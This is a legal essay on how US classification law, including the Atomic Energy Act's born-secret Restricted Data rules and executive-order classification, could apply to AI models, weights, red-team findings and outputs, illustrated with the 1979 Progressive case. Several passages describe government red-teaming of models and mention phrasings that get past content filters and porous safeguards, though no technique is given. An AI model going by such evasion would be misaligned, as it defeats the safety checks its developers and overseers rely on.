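# The born-secret doctrine and the classification of privately generated AI knowledge

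## How the United States makes information secret, and what in AI could be covered

The born-secret doctrine, also called "born classified", is the rule in American law that certain nuclear information is secret from the moment it comes into existence. Under the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, this information is called Restricted Data and is secret without any official having to classify it. The government applies the rule even to people who work the information out on their own. Nearly everything else the United States keeps secret is secret because an official chose to classify it, under rules that presidents set by executive order. The government has at times also tried to hold back privately produced knowledge in other fields, including cryptography and biology, and the same issue has now come up with artificial intelligence (AI).

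Suppose a company trains an AI model without using any government secrets, and officials then test it on weapons topics and find its answers good enough to worry them. The government might want to keep secret the answers, the testers' conclusion that the model can produce them, the model itself, or the research that made it possible. The law does not treat all of these alike.

### Classification by executive order

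The system that covers most secrets rests on the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which President Barack Obama signed in December of that year. The usual name for what it covers is National Security Information. An official may newly classify something under the order only when four conditions hold together:

- The official has written authority to classify, which comes from the president, the vice president, or an agency head or other official whom the president has designated.
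- The US government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
- The subject falls within one of eight listed categories.
- The official concludes that it is reasonable to expect damage to national security from unauthorized disclosure, and can identify or describe that damage.

This order was still in force in the second half of 2026. The Energy Department's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations cited it as current in August. The Public Interest Declassification Board, the official advisory body on declassification, said in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) that it was still evaluating structural reform of the classification system. Lauren Harper, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (September 2026), urged Congress to write the rules into statute because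 executive orders still supplied almost all of them.

Original decisions of this kind are rare. Far more often, someone with access to a secret restates it in a new document and copies over the marking, which the order calls derivative classification. Harper reports 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones for fiscal year 2017, the last year with government-wide data. In AI testing, a government tester with the right training who recognizes an existing secret in a model's answer can immediately mark the test report as classified, based on the earlier decision.

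Whether a private company's own work can be classified depends almost entirely on whether the government owns, produced or controls it (the government-control test). Subject matter is seldom an obstacle, because the eight categories of classifiable information include cryptology, "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", the vulnerabilities and capabilities of certain systems, and the development of weapons of mass destruction.

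The White House's 2009 order also includes the test in its definition of "information", so the limit applies even to rules that look broader, such as the one on classification by compilation. Under that rule, an official may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that none reveals alone and that meets the order's standards. A model trained on public text might well put together such a collection, but the collection is not "information" under the order unless the government owns, produced or controls it.

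Earlier presidents spelled out the protection for private work more fully. Jimmy Carter's *Executive Order 12065* (1978) barred officials from classifying a product of non-government research that neither used nor revealed classified information the researcher had earlier received, unless the government acquired "a proprietary interest in the product". Ronald Reagan revoked that order in April 1982, and the order now in force has no such sentence. Bill Clinton's 1995 order instead defined "control" as the authority of the agency that originates information, or its successor, to regulate access to it. Under that definition, an agency could hardly control something that a company had originated. Obama's order replaced Clinton's and left "control" undefined.

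A government lawyer could argue that any legal power to restrict access to a model, whether through a testing agreement or an export rule, amounts to control. But this reading would make the test nearly meaningless, since the government would then control whatever it had some power to restrict.

Agencies' own rules also support the opposite view. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification* section for companies with security clearances covers work they develop outside their classified contracts. If previously unclassified, such work is eligible for classification only if it incorporates classified information the company had already received and also passes the government-control test. A company that suspects its work ought to be secret has to protect it and send it to the interested agency for a decision. NASA has a milder rule, in the Code's *Proprietary information* section, for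 a proposal that it rejects but would think worth classifying "if it were under Government jurisdiction". NASA is then to explain to the company why safeguarding would be appropriate, but this explanation is only advice. Neither rule settles how a court would interpret "control", though both suggest how officials have understood it.

Even a valid decision to classify has limited force outside government. According to *Classification Under Executive Orders*, a history of the system written while Clinton's order was in effect, an executive order mainly governs executive agencies and cannot override an act of Congress, and people who disobey one face reprimands or job loss, not prosecution. The White House's 2009 order provides for sanctions against federal officers and employees and the government's contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees, and does not list companies with none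 of these ties. Criminal liability has to come from statutes, such as a 1950 act against government employees who give classified information to foreign agents.

Officials also may not classify "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security", a phrase that Carter's order already contained. This limit probably protects less than it seems to, because officials are most likely to want to classify research they already think is clearly related to national security, and the order leaves that initial judgment to them. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify information, officials are supposed to leave it unclassified, but the order expressly denies that this instruction creates any right a researcher could enforce in court.

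### Models, weights and red-teaming

The AI models at issue are mostly language models, programs that produce text in reply to text. To train one, a developer runs an automated process that gradually adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model predicts its training text well. Further rounds of training teach it to answer questions and carry out tasks. The finished numbers, called the model weights, determine what the model does, and anyone who has them can run it. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

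Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in questions. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The difference matters for secrecy because a developer that keeps its weights can screen conversations with a content filter, which is software that flags or blocks dangerous ones. A person who has downloaded the weights can run the model without a filter.

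Training spreads what a model learns across a great many numbers, called weights, rather than storing it as sentences in a file. The usual way to find out what a model can explain is to ask it repeatedly and in different ways. Red-teaming is an organized, adversarial form of this, in which testers try to make the model produce harmful output. On some weapons topics, only people with access to secrets can judge how good an answer is, so government staff have taken part. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's Claude models.

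### Output, finding, weights and method

An output is the text a model produces in reply to a request. Under the executive order, it seems to matter who made the request. When a private customer asks, the government neither owns nor produced the reply, and it controls the reply only on the broad reading of "control". When a government employee asks while testing the model, the government can plausibly claim that it produced the reply, or that the company produced it for the government, and an official could then classify the transcript. The same paragraph might therefore be classified in a government test log and unclassified on a customer's screen, because the order's criteria include where information came from as well as its content. Nuclear output is the exception, because the Atomic Energy Act does not require government control.

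A finding is a tester's conclusion about a model, for example that it can take a novice through a step that used to need an expert, or that a certain kind of phrasing gets past its content filter. Findings by government testers are the easiest of these things to classify, because the government plainly produced them. The White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyber operations, and to share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". A company therefore might not learn everything that officials have concluded about its own product.

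If a company's own red team works without government money or government secrets, its findings belong to the company and fall outside the order. They could come within it if an agency commissions the tests, or if officials supply classified questions and the company's report repeats them. Officials may not classify a finding to spare an organization embarrassment or to restrain competition, so they cannot keep a result secret just because it would hurt a developer's reputation.

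Weights are harder to fit into the law because the company owns them, and letting officials test a model does not transfer ownership. Under the White House's June 2026 order, developers could voluntarily give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners, with protection for the developers' intellectual property.

It is also unclear in what sense a model's weights hold information. Energy Department regulations define information as "facts, data, or knowledge", separate from the medium that carries it. They define classified matter as anything physical or electronic that "contains or reveals" classified information. Nobody could read a weapon design from a list of weights, so it is debatable whether the weights "contain" one. "Reveals" fits better, because someone who runs the model might get the design out of it.

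In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Zhang and Henderson suggest that, for nuclear information, a model's weights might be born secret if the public can retrieve the information from them, as with an open-weight model. If the developer can stop the model from giving the information out, they suggest that perhaps only the outputs are born secret. This ties secrecy to the actual danger, but it also makes the legal status of identical weights depend on the software around them. Zhang and Henderson call the safeguards that developers add after training "fairly porous".

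The government can restrict a model without classifying it. On June 12, 2026, it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes this as the first use of such controls to limit foreign access to frontier models. Anthropic could not at the time restrict Fable 5 to US citizens, so it switched off access to the affected models worldwide while it worked on the government's concerns. For a model sold as a service, the practical effect was about as drastic as classification would have been.

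The research method is the knowledge of how to build the model: the algorithms, the training procedure and the data preparation. It need not contain anything about weapons, and it may have many harmless uses. An official could still treat it as a scientific or technological matter relating to national security, although the limit on classifying basic research would give a general technique some protection. The larger obstacle to classification is again that the company did the work itself. A federal contract would change this, since the company would then be producing the method for the government. But under the executive order, classifying one laboratory's government-funded method would not apply to a competitor that had found the same method independently with its own money.

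## The Atomic Energy Act's Restricted Data provisions

A finding that falls within the Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data is restricted no matter who made it or who paid for it. This includes findings that a laboratory makes independently and with its own money.

### Why Congress wrote the Act this way

American physicists began keeping nuclear secrets before their government asked them to. Quist describes in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* how Leo Szilard, then at Columbia University, began urging colleagues in the United States, Britain and France in February 1939 to withhold their work on nuclear fission. Officials left the matter to them. At a meeting of the government's uranium committee in April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they felt necessary. By June, a committee under the physicist Gregory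 Breit was reviewing fission papers before publication. Journals eventually printed the withheld papers under their original dates, so the authors kept the credit.

One withheld paper showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong, and relied on heavy water for the rest of the war, though they never had enough of it. Quist thinks the German program might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result. This is fairly good evidence that withholding privately produced nuclear knowledge can matter, although the people who withheld this paper did so voluntarily.

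After the war, Congress wanted firmer control over atomic information. Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, of December 1945, would have restricted only technical information related to nuclear science and left the basic science free. This distinction was hard to draw. One witness told the Senate committee that basic knowledge and practical know-how "run into one another in indescribable confusion". Many in Congress also thought the Espionage Act of 1917 too weak to protect atomic information, and early in 1946 news broke of Soviet spying on atomic work in the United States and Canada. The final Act, which became law on August 1, 1946, dropped McMahon's distinction and put nearly all information about atomic energy into a single restricted category.

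A rule that covered private inventors probably seemed less drastic then than it does now. The government owned nearly all the fissionable material in the country and controlled every stage of the work, from uranium mining to finished weapons. As Quist points out, almost all new atomic information therefore originated inside a secret government program.

That began to change in the 1950s, when companies wanted to build power reactors and President Dwight Eisenhower wanted to share civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 replaced the 1946 Act, keeping the Restricted Data category but making the data easier to release. Until then the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge, could release data only if publication would not adversely affect "the common defense and security". The 1954 Act requires only that publication pose no "undue risk",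 which lets officials accept some risk for the sake of a benefit. Congress also told the Commission to review its secrets continuously and added industrial progress and public understanding to the reasons for sharing nuclear information. From 1955, companies could get permits to see Restricted Data for civilian business. The Commission's powers over secrecy passed to a successor agency in 1975 and to the Department of Energy in 1977.

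The 1946 definition of Restricted Data had covered the manufacture and use of atomic weapons, and Congress now added their design. It also replaced the term "fissionable material" with "special nuclear material" to include fuel for fusion reactors. As private companies entered the field, the law still treated nearly everything they might discover there as secret unless officials released it.

### What counts as Restricted Data

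Restricted Data means "all data concerning" any of three subjects:

- The design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons.
- The production of special nuclear material, which chiefly means plutonium and enriched uranium.
- The use of special nuclear material to produce energy.

The definition leaves out data that the Energy Department has declassified or has moved to another category under the Act.

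The phrase "all data" is not limited by who produced the data, who owns them or what form they take. A weapons laboratory's blueprint and an amateur's sketch can both qualify. Foreign origin makes no difference either, since the Act has a special procedure for removing information about other countries' nuclear programs from the category, which implies that the category includes it to begin with. The definition also does not require that disclosure be harmful. The Department considers harm only when deciding whether it can release something.

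Taken literally, the third subject would make the ordinary running of a nuclear power station secret if the Department had not declassified so much about civilian reactors. Because the definition excludes only data that has been declassified, officials have to act to release information, whereas under the executive order they have to act to classify it. Quist writes that the government has no power to determine that information is Restricted Data, only the power to declassify it. He concedes in a footnote that this is not strictly true, because the Energy Department decides whether information falls within the definition. That power is important for private work, where people often disagree about what the definition covers.

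The Energy and Defense Departments can jointly move information about the military use of nuclear weapons from Restricted Data into a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name.

Officials have also allowed an exception to secrecy at birth. Under notices of 1967 and 1972, researchers could study new methods of separating isotopes, the step that enriches uranium, without secrecy until a method showed "reasonable potential" to produce practical quantities of special nuclear material. The two established methods stayed secret. Quist remarks that such information becomes classified only at "adolescence". The exception is sensible, since most new ideas for enrichment presumably fail, but it is hard to reconcile with a definition that covers all data on the subject from the start.

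### Offenses and injunctions

The Act does not forbid anyone to produce Restricted Data. Quist notes that people without a security clearance could therefore create information that they are then not allowed to possess.

The U.S. Code sets out the crimes involving Restricted Data in four sections: *Communication of Restricted Data*, *Receipt of Restricted Data*, *Tampering with Restricted Data* and *Disclosure of Restricted Data*.

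| Offense | Who can commit it | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating, with intent | Anyone who has the data, lawfully or not | Intent to injure the United States or secure an advantage for a foreign nation | Life in prison or a $100,000 fine, or both |
| Communicating, with reason to believe | Anyone who has the data, lawfully or not | Reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure the United States or secure an advantage for a foreign nation | Ten years in prison or a $50,000 fine, or both |
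| Receiving | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or secure an advantage for a foreign nation | Life in prison or a $100,000 fine, or both |
| Tampering | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or secure an advantage for a foreign nation | Life in prison or a $20,000 fine, or both |
| Disclosing to an unauthorized person | Current and former federal employees, service members, contractors, licensees and their staff, and anyone who conspires with them | Knowledge, or reason to believe, that the data are Restricted Data and the recipient is unauthorized | A $12,500 fine |

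For a private researcher or publisher, the "reason to believe" offense is the most important. The government does not have to prove that the author meant harm, and the recipient can be "any individual or person", including an American reader. The U.S. Code does require reason to believe that the data "will be utilized" to injure the United States or to give an advantage to a foreign nation, which need not be an enemy. This is more demanding than reason to believe that someone might use the data that way. Authors who thought their article would improve public debate, and that foreign governments already knew its contents, would have a serious defense. The text does not expressly require the author to know that the data are Restricted Data, though a court might well read in that requirement.

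The disclosure offense does not require an expectation of harm, but it mostly applies to people with government ties. It does not cover an outsider who publishes alone. It might cover a journalist who arranges to receive Restricted Data from a federal employee, because the section also covers conspiracy. The tampering offense is narrower still and applies only to documents and objects used in producing special nuclear material, or in atomic research that the government conducts or pays for or that uses special nuclear material, so a private theorist can destroy old notes without violating it.

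Until 1990, prosecutors could bring charges of communicating, receiving or tampering with Restricted Data only at the Attorney General's express direction. Congress removed this requirement that year, according to an amendment note in the U.S. Code.

The U.S. Code's *Injunction proceedings* allows the Attorney General to ask a court to stop anyone who "is about to engage" in a violation of the Act, or of a regulation or order under it. The Energy Department must show that the violation is coming. When the threatened act is publication, the injunction is a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before it happens. The government obtained one against *The Progressive* magazine in 1979. Injunctions appeal to officials because prosecution after publication cannot make the information secret again. An injunction also avoids a jury trial. However, the government still has to show that publication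 would violate the law, so the author's state of mind remains relevant.

### How the Energy Department applies the Act

The Department's detailed rules are inLitle 10, Part 1045 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). The Department first issued them in the late 1990s. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), which rewrote the rules, describes the Department's authority over Restricted Data as government-wide, so other agencies have to follow its decisions. Part 1045 applies to people with access to nuclear secrets and to "any person" who generates information that might be Restricted Data.

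The Department presumes that new information within the definition is Restricted Data until the Director of its Office of Classification makes an initial determination. The Director must first make sure that nobody is using secrecy for a forbidden purpose, such as hiding an administrative error. The Director then consults a list of six kinds of information that the Department generally presumes are classified, including detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in making nuclear material. A second list covers fourteen kinds that it presumes are unclassified, including basic science and most information on civilian power reactors.

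The Director starts from these presumptions but also weighs seven criteria. Some concern harm, such as whether publication would help another country or a terrorist group get a nuclear weapon. Others concern benefits, such as the information's value for public discussion and economic growth. Another is whether the information is already so widely known that classifying it would damage the credibility of the classification system. If significant doubt remains about the need for secrecy, the Director cannot classify it.

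Quist doubted that an earlier version of this last rule was lawful. If the Act itself makes information secret, an official cannot decline to classify it, and can only find that it falls outside the definition or declassify it. The current rules raise the same difficulty because they allow new information to be classified only if its unauthorized release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk, a condition that the statutory definition does not contain. This extra condition may not matter much for the government's own work. Quist notes that in practice officials consider whether new information fits the definition and whether they could immediately declassify it at the same time. It matters more for private work, because people outside government need to know what the law requires of them before any official has looked at what they wrote.

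#### Private work and review before release

Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify information as Restricted Data if people in the United States generated it privately, without a government contract. The decision must be in writing, and neither official can delegate it. The Department must then notify the public through the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. The notice need not reveal any details, and it must protect both the private party's interests and national security. A Secretary first used this power in 2001, for work on enriching uranium with lasers.

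The rules set no deadline for the Secretary, so a private author could in principle wait indefinitely. But when an agency's own staff find material that no existing guidance covers, the Director must report a decision within 90 days of receiving it.

Part 1045 also requires "any person" who generates or possesses material that potentially contains Restricted Data, and who intends to release it publicly, to have the Department review it first. Until then, the person must protect it at the highest level of classification it might need. Read literally, this applies to a physics professor without a clearance and to a magazine editor.

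The consequences for an author who ignored the review requirement are unclear. For most violations the rules mention only administrative sanctions, such as suspension, which mean little to someone who does not work for the government. But the injunction section also covers violations of regulations, so the government could argue that skipping the review is enough for a court to stop publication, whether or not the material turns out to be secret. This argument would be aggressive because it would in effect require a license to publish on an entire subject, and a court would probably see a serious First Amendment problem.

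#### Published information and the no-comment policy

Relying on published sources makes an author safer but does not guarantee safety. An unauthorized disclosure does not automatically declassify Restricted Data, although the Department will consider declassifying it if the disclosure is "sufficiently authoritative or credible". If officials have not yet ruled on a piece of information, the fact that it is widely known counts against classifying it but does not decide the matter. Protection is strongest for new information in a subject that the Department had already declassified, because the Director cannot classify such information once it has spread widely in the open literature. Even this limited power to classify was a change, since according to Quist, officials had earlier interpreted the Act to mean that Restricted Data could never be reclassified after its release.

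The no-comment policy makes it harder for authors to learn whether their work contains Restricted Data. People with access to Restricted Data may not confirm or expand on the classification status or technical accuracy of published material that they know or suspect to be Restricted Data. The Department reasons that a comment can do more damage than the publication did. If many conflicting accounts of a weapon circulate, a knowledgeable person who confirms one of them tells readers which to believe.

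This is a good reason, but the policy means that the people best placed to tell authors whether a passage is dangerous have to keep quiet. Authors can send a manuscript to the Department for review, but this alerts the government to a publication it might try to stop.

#### Classification by compilation

Part 1045 also covers two ways that unclassified information can become classified when combined. An association combines two or more different unclassified facts in a specific way that produces a classified statement. A compilation brings together a large number of often similar unclassified items, whose "selection, arrangement, or completeness" may add enough value to justify classifying the whole. A trained official can classify a compilation if an existing classification guide covers it; otherwise, the Director decides. Officials never mark a compilation paragraph by paragraph, because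 no single paragraph is classified on its own.

Unlike the executive order's compilation rule, the Restricted Data compilation rule has no government-control test, so it could in principle cover a private person's collection of facts from public libraries. The Secretary would presumably still have to make the decision.

The Act's definition of Restricted Data excludes data that the Department has declassified. If every item in a collection has been declassified, the government has to argue that the collection is itself new data. This argument is plausible if the author has worked out how the items fit together, because that relationship is a further fact. It is much less plausible if the author has only gathered items that anyone could look up, even if having them in one place is convenient.

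#### Challenges and appeals

People with access to Restricted Data who think a classification is wrong can bring a formal challenge. The agency that receives it has to give a first response within 60 days. If it has not responded within 180 days, the challenger can appeal to the Director of the Office of Classification, and then to a more senior official in the Department. The rules encourage such challenges and forbid retaliation against employees who make them.

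Members of the public can instead submit a declassification proposal, for which Part 1045 sets no deadline. It is unclear which route is open to private authors whose own work the Secretary has classified. They have access to the information in the ordinary sense, but the challenge procedure seems designed for people with clearances. People who request the release of existing documents can also appeal a refusal within the Department. They cannot take a dispute over Restricted Data to the interagency panel that hears appeals about National Security Information, because the executive order does not govern Restricted Data. The Department's decision is therefore final unless a court overturns it.

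#### The attempt to add an expiry date in 2026

These rules nearly got an expiry date in 2026. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating*, published on May 29, 2026, would have made Part 1045 expire on July 13, 2031 unless the Department extended it. The Department was carrying out an April 2025 executive order that called for expiry dates in many energy regulations. Most of the affected rules would have expired after one year, but the Department allowed five years for Part 1045 and six others that concern secrecy and security.

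The Department of Energy withdrew the rule on July 9, four days before it was to take effect, after receiving critical comments. *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), by the law firm Foley & Lardner, explains that the Department could still adopt an identical proposal, which was then pending with no announced timetable. The Code of Federal Regulations for July 13 has no expiry section in Part 1045.

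If Part 1045 lapsed, Restricted Data would still exist, because the statute creates the category. But the Department would lose its rules for applying it, including the requirement that the Secretary or Deputy Secretary personally decide whether to classify privately generated information. Private researchers might then be worse off.

### When private information becomes secret

The requirement that the Secretary make a decision is hard to reconcile with the idea that Restricted Data is born secret. If private information is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, the Secretary seems to have nothing left to decide.

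The case for secrecy at birth starts with the statute's definition of Restricted Data, which covers "all data", makes no exception for private work and does not mention any determination. The criminal sections apply to Restricted Data as the Act defines it. A department cannot repeal part of a statute by regulation, so the Secretary's signature could only confirm a status the information already had. Part 1045 gives this reading some support, because the Department presumes new information to be classified until someone rules on it and expects people to seek review before they publish.

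The argument that private information becomes secret only when an official signs relies on other parts of the same regulation. The Department "may classify" private information as Restricted Data, and "this may only be done in writing" by one of the two officials. That wording would be strange if the information were already classified. The presumption of secrecy also lasts until the Director of the Office of Classification makes a determination. The Director cannot make that determination for private information, which suggests that the Department wrote the presumption with its own programs in mind. The *Federal Register* notice also makes more sense if something changes when the Secretary signs. Another argument is fairness. People can hardly obey a secrecy rule when nobody has told them that it covers their work, and courts tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's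 favor.

This second reading still needs a basis in the Act. The Department might say that it has used its power to declassify to release, in effect, all private nuclear information until the Secretary decides otherwise. But the Act allows it to declassify data that it has determined "can be published without undue risk", and it cannot easily have determined this about information it has never seen.

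Most of the provisions fit together if private work can be Restricted Data from the start but becomes classified, in Part 1045's sense, only when the Secretary signs. The regulation repeats the statutory definition of Restricted Data but separately defines "classified information" as information "determined to be" Restricted Data or one of the related categories. Quist observes that the Act itself never directly calls Restricted Data classified.

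This seems the most natural interpretation of the two texts together, but the absence of a signature would not give private authors a complete defense, because the offenses depend on whether something is Restricted Data. It would still help a good deal, because a prosecutor would have to show that an author had reason to believe someone would use the data to injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation, at a time when no official had said the data were sensitive. The injunction against *The Progressive* does not settle the issue, since it came almost two decades before the Department first issued these rules.

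Britain's Atomic Energy Act 1946 largely avoids the issue because it does not create a category of secret data. Section 11 makes it an offense to communicate, without a minister's consent, information that the person knows describes an existing or proposed atomic energy plant, how it operates, or a process used in it. As in the United States, this can apply to private work. But the minister must consent if satisfied that the information is unimportant for defense, and once information has lawfully reached the general public, anyone may repeat it. Because the offense arises only when someone communicates the information, a court would not have to decide whether it was secret before then.

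## The Progressive magazine case of 1979

In March 1979 the US government asked a federal court to stop *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly based in Madison, Wisconsin, from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had never had access to classified weapons documents. The government still argued that parts of his article were Restricted Data, and the judge agreed. But the government dropped the case before an appeals court ruled.

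Two earlier episodes had already suggested that people without access to secrets could work out a good deal about nuclear weapons from published material.

### Designing weapons from public sources

In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment, after whichever country might be next to get the bomb. *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, a State Department memo by Fulton, described the aim as judging how much help such a country would get from the open literature.

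According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified records, the laboratory kept its own secrets out of the work by requiring the physicists to avoid classified information. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, so that an expert's "raised eyebrows" would not reveal whether they were on the right track. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. Dobson and Selden finished their design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. James Frank, an experienced Livermore weapon designer, later told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang".

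Frank did not think that just any three physicists could have done the same, since the laboratory had picked unusually good ones. A country would still have needed plutonium or enriched uranium, which the National Security Archive considers the greatest obstacle to getting a weapon.

The participants received security clearances because the law would treat any design they produced as born classified. The only unclassified facts about the experiment were that it had used open sources and that it had succeeded. When the Energy Department eventually released reports on it, reviewers removed even the list of publications that the physicists had consulted. Removing the list makes some sense, because it would save the next reader much of the search. However, Dobson and Selden worked at a government laboratory, so the government would have had a strong claim to control their design even without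 a born-secret rule.

John Aristotle Phillips had no such ties. As a Princeton undergraduate in 1976, he wanted to show that an average physics student could design a bomb on paper, and that the government therefore needed to guard plutonium better. The physicist Freeman Dyson supervised the paper but refused to share any secrets. Phillips worked from declassified books and reports, his own calculations, and phone calls to companies under false pretenses. Dyson gave him an A, though he thought the design far too sketchy for anyone to say whether it would explode. Dyson was frightened by how quickly a 20-year-old had collected the information.

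The government probably did not classify the paper, although a common story says it did. Time magazine wrote that the paper "had to be classified by the Federal Government", and Zhang and Henderson repeat the claim. Dyson took the paper out of circulation, and the government never seized it. In *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, a column in Princeton's alumni magazine, Lange recounts that Dyson and Phillips gladly took the story to the press, and mentions no official attempt to suppress it. The authorities knew about the paper, because Phillips went to the FBI in 1977 after someone from the Pakistani embassy tried to buy it. Phillips later wrote a book about the affair.

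The story may still be partly true, because if the paper contained Restricted Data, it was secret by law without anyone having to classify it. But no official seems to have acted on that theory, so the episode did not test it.

### How Morland wrote his article

Morland got much of his access from the Energy Department. According to *The H Bomb Case*, an account of the dispute, the magazine's managing editor Samuel Day formally debated Department official Charles Gilbert. Over a beer afterward, Day said he would like to tour the country's nuclear weapons factories, and to his surprise Gilbert agreed. Day then met Morland, a former Air Force pilot who had put together a slide show on nuclear weapons, and they decided that Morland would take the tour.

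Morland had an economics degree and had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. Over six months he visited weapons plants and interviewed employees with the Department's permission, usually telling them who he was and what he was doing. He also persuaded Representative Ronald Dellums to send the Department questions about plutonium production, and the Department classified the questions. Morland and Day hoped that explaining the weapons would encourage public debate and advance disarmament.

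Someone may have leaked classified information to Morland during these interviews, deliberately or by accident. He was therefore less isolated from government knowledge than the Livermore physicists, whose supervisors had tried to prevent even unintended hints.

Day sent drafts to outside reviewers, and one reached George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rathjens had for years challenged his students to produce a workable hydrogen bomb design, and none had succeeded. He called the magazine and urged it not to publish Morland's article. When the editors dismissed his advice, he sent the draft to the Energy Department.

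The editors also approached the Department themselves. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), trial judge Robert Warren found that the Department received a copy of the article on February 27, with a letter from Day asking it to verify the technical accuracy. The Department's Director of Classification and an assistant secretary, Duane Sewell, concluded that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data. Under today's no-comment policy, officials could not answer a request like Day's.

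The Department's general counsel called the editors on March 1 to ask them not to publish. Sewell met them the next day and offered to help rewrite the secret passages so that the magazine could publish the rest. On March 7 the magazine's lawyer replied that it would publish unless the government promptly obtained a restraining order, and the government sued the following day. The local federal judge withdrew because he was a friend of the magazine, so the case went to Warren, who sat in Milwaukee. On March 9 he issued a temporary restraining order, saying that he would think long and hard before giving the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, then the dictator of Uganda.

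### The two sides' arguments

In *‘Born Classified’*, a column published while the restraining order was in force, Goodale (1979) called the government's theory unique. The theory required no proof that anyone had classified the information or that it had leaked.

The government had two answers to the objection that Morland had used public sources. It argued first that some of the article's contents had never been published. It also argued that even public information could be censored if it was "drawn together, synthesized and collated" in a way that threatened immediate and irreparable harm. Under this second argument, an author could break the law without including any new facts.

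The magazine's lawyers replied that any diligent person could find the same material, and that other countries already had it or could get it. They relied on Judge Learned Hand's holding that the Espionage Act of 1917 did not cover information in the public domain. They also argued that the Atomic Energy Act did not authorize prior restraints, or was unconstitutional if it did. In its own summary of the case, The Progressive says it accepted that press freedom is not absolute but denied that the article would do direct and immediate harm.

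Respected scientists supported each side. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics, said in a sworn statement for the government that the published literature did not reveal the ideas in Morland's manuscript, and that he did not believe scientists outside the weapons programs knew them. Theodore Postol, who worked at the government's Argonne laboratory, said in a sworn statement for the magazine that any competent physicist could derive the information from an encyclopedia article. Ray Kidder, a weapon designer at Livermore, later supported the magazine too.

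Warren decided the case on written statements and the lawyers' arguments, so he had to choose between these experts without seeing them cross-examined. The Federation of American Scientists, whose members included half of America's Nobel laureates, took part as an outside adviser. Someone suggested that the court appoint its own panel of experts, but Warren thought this would only add more opinions. He also heard part of the case in secret. Morland and the editors refused security clearances, which would have required them to sign agreements restricting what they could publish. Their lawyers accepted clearances but could not tell their clients what they learned in the closed hearings. The defendants therefore could not read some of the most important evidence about their article.

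### Judge Warren's reasoning

On March 26 Warren ruled that the government was entitled to a preliminary injunction, which would forbid publication of the disputed passages until the case ended. To his knowledge, it would be the first prior restraint of this kind on a publication in the country's history.

#### When public facts add up to a secret

Warren found that the article contained ideas vital to the hydrogen bomb that he could not find in any public source. He accepted that some of the material had appeared in scattered places, but thought the article more complete, accurate and detailed than anything yet published. He also thought an author needed skill to ask the right questions and recognize which facts were relevant. As an example of such skill, he cited the physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

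This reasoning supports treating a combination of public facts as a secret. But Warren did not have to rely on it alone, because he also found that some of the ideas were not public. The opinion is therefore weaker support for restraining an author who uses only public facts.

The Taylor example also supports the magazine's case. If one capable person could work out a secret from a photograph, a foreign government with a team of physicists presumably could too. Warren answered that the article might still save a medium-sized country from pursuing mistaken ideas, and so help it get the hydrogen bomb sooner. He did not think it would let anyone build one in a basement, because the work required a large industrial base and many skilled people. Only five countries then had hydrogen bombs, by his count 26 years after the first American one, which he took as a sign that the knowledge was not easy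 to come by.

#### "Reason to believe"

The government relied on the Act's "reason to believe" offense. Warren held that publishing in a magazine counts as communicating Restricted Data. He also found that the defendants had reason to believe the article would harm the United States or help a foreign nation.

Warren wrote very little about what the defendants believed. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, had sworn that he was "totally convinced" publication would benefit the country by showing that its security did not depend on secrecy. Warren quoted this, but he pointed mainly to his conclusion that not all the information was public when he found that the defendants had the required state of mind. Zhang and Henderson argue that he treated the publisher's intent as a given once the government had proved that the information could do harm, and they think a court could reason similarly about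 the developers of an AI model.

This is a fair criticism, although the government had some evidence about the defendants' state of mind. Officials had told the editors on March 1 and 2 that publication would help foreign countries. But if such a warning is enough, the government can create the required state of mind by telephoning an author, and an author who honestly disagrees has almost no defense. It is also easy to predict that nearly any useful technical information will give an "advantage to any foreign nation." Warren nevertheless held that the law was neither too vague nor too broad as applied to this case.

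#### The Pentagon Papers and prior restraint

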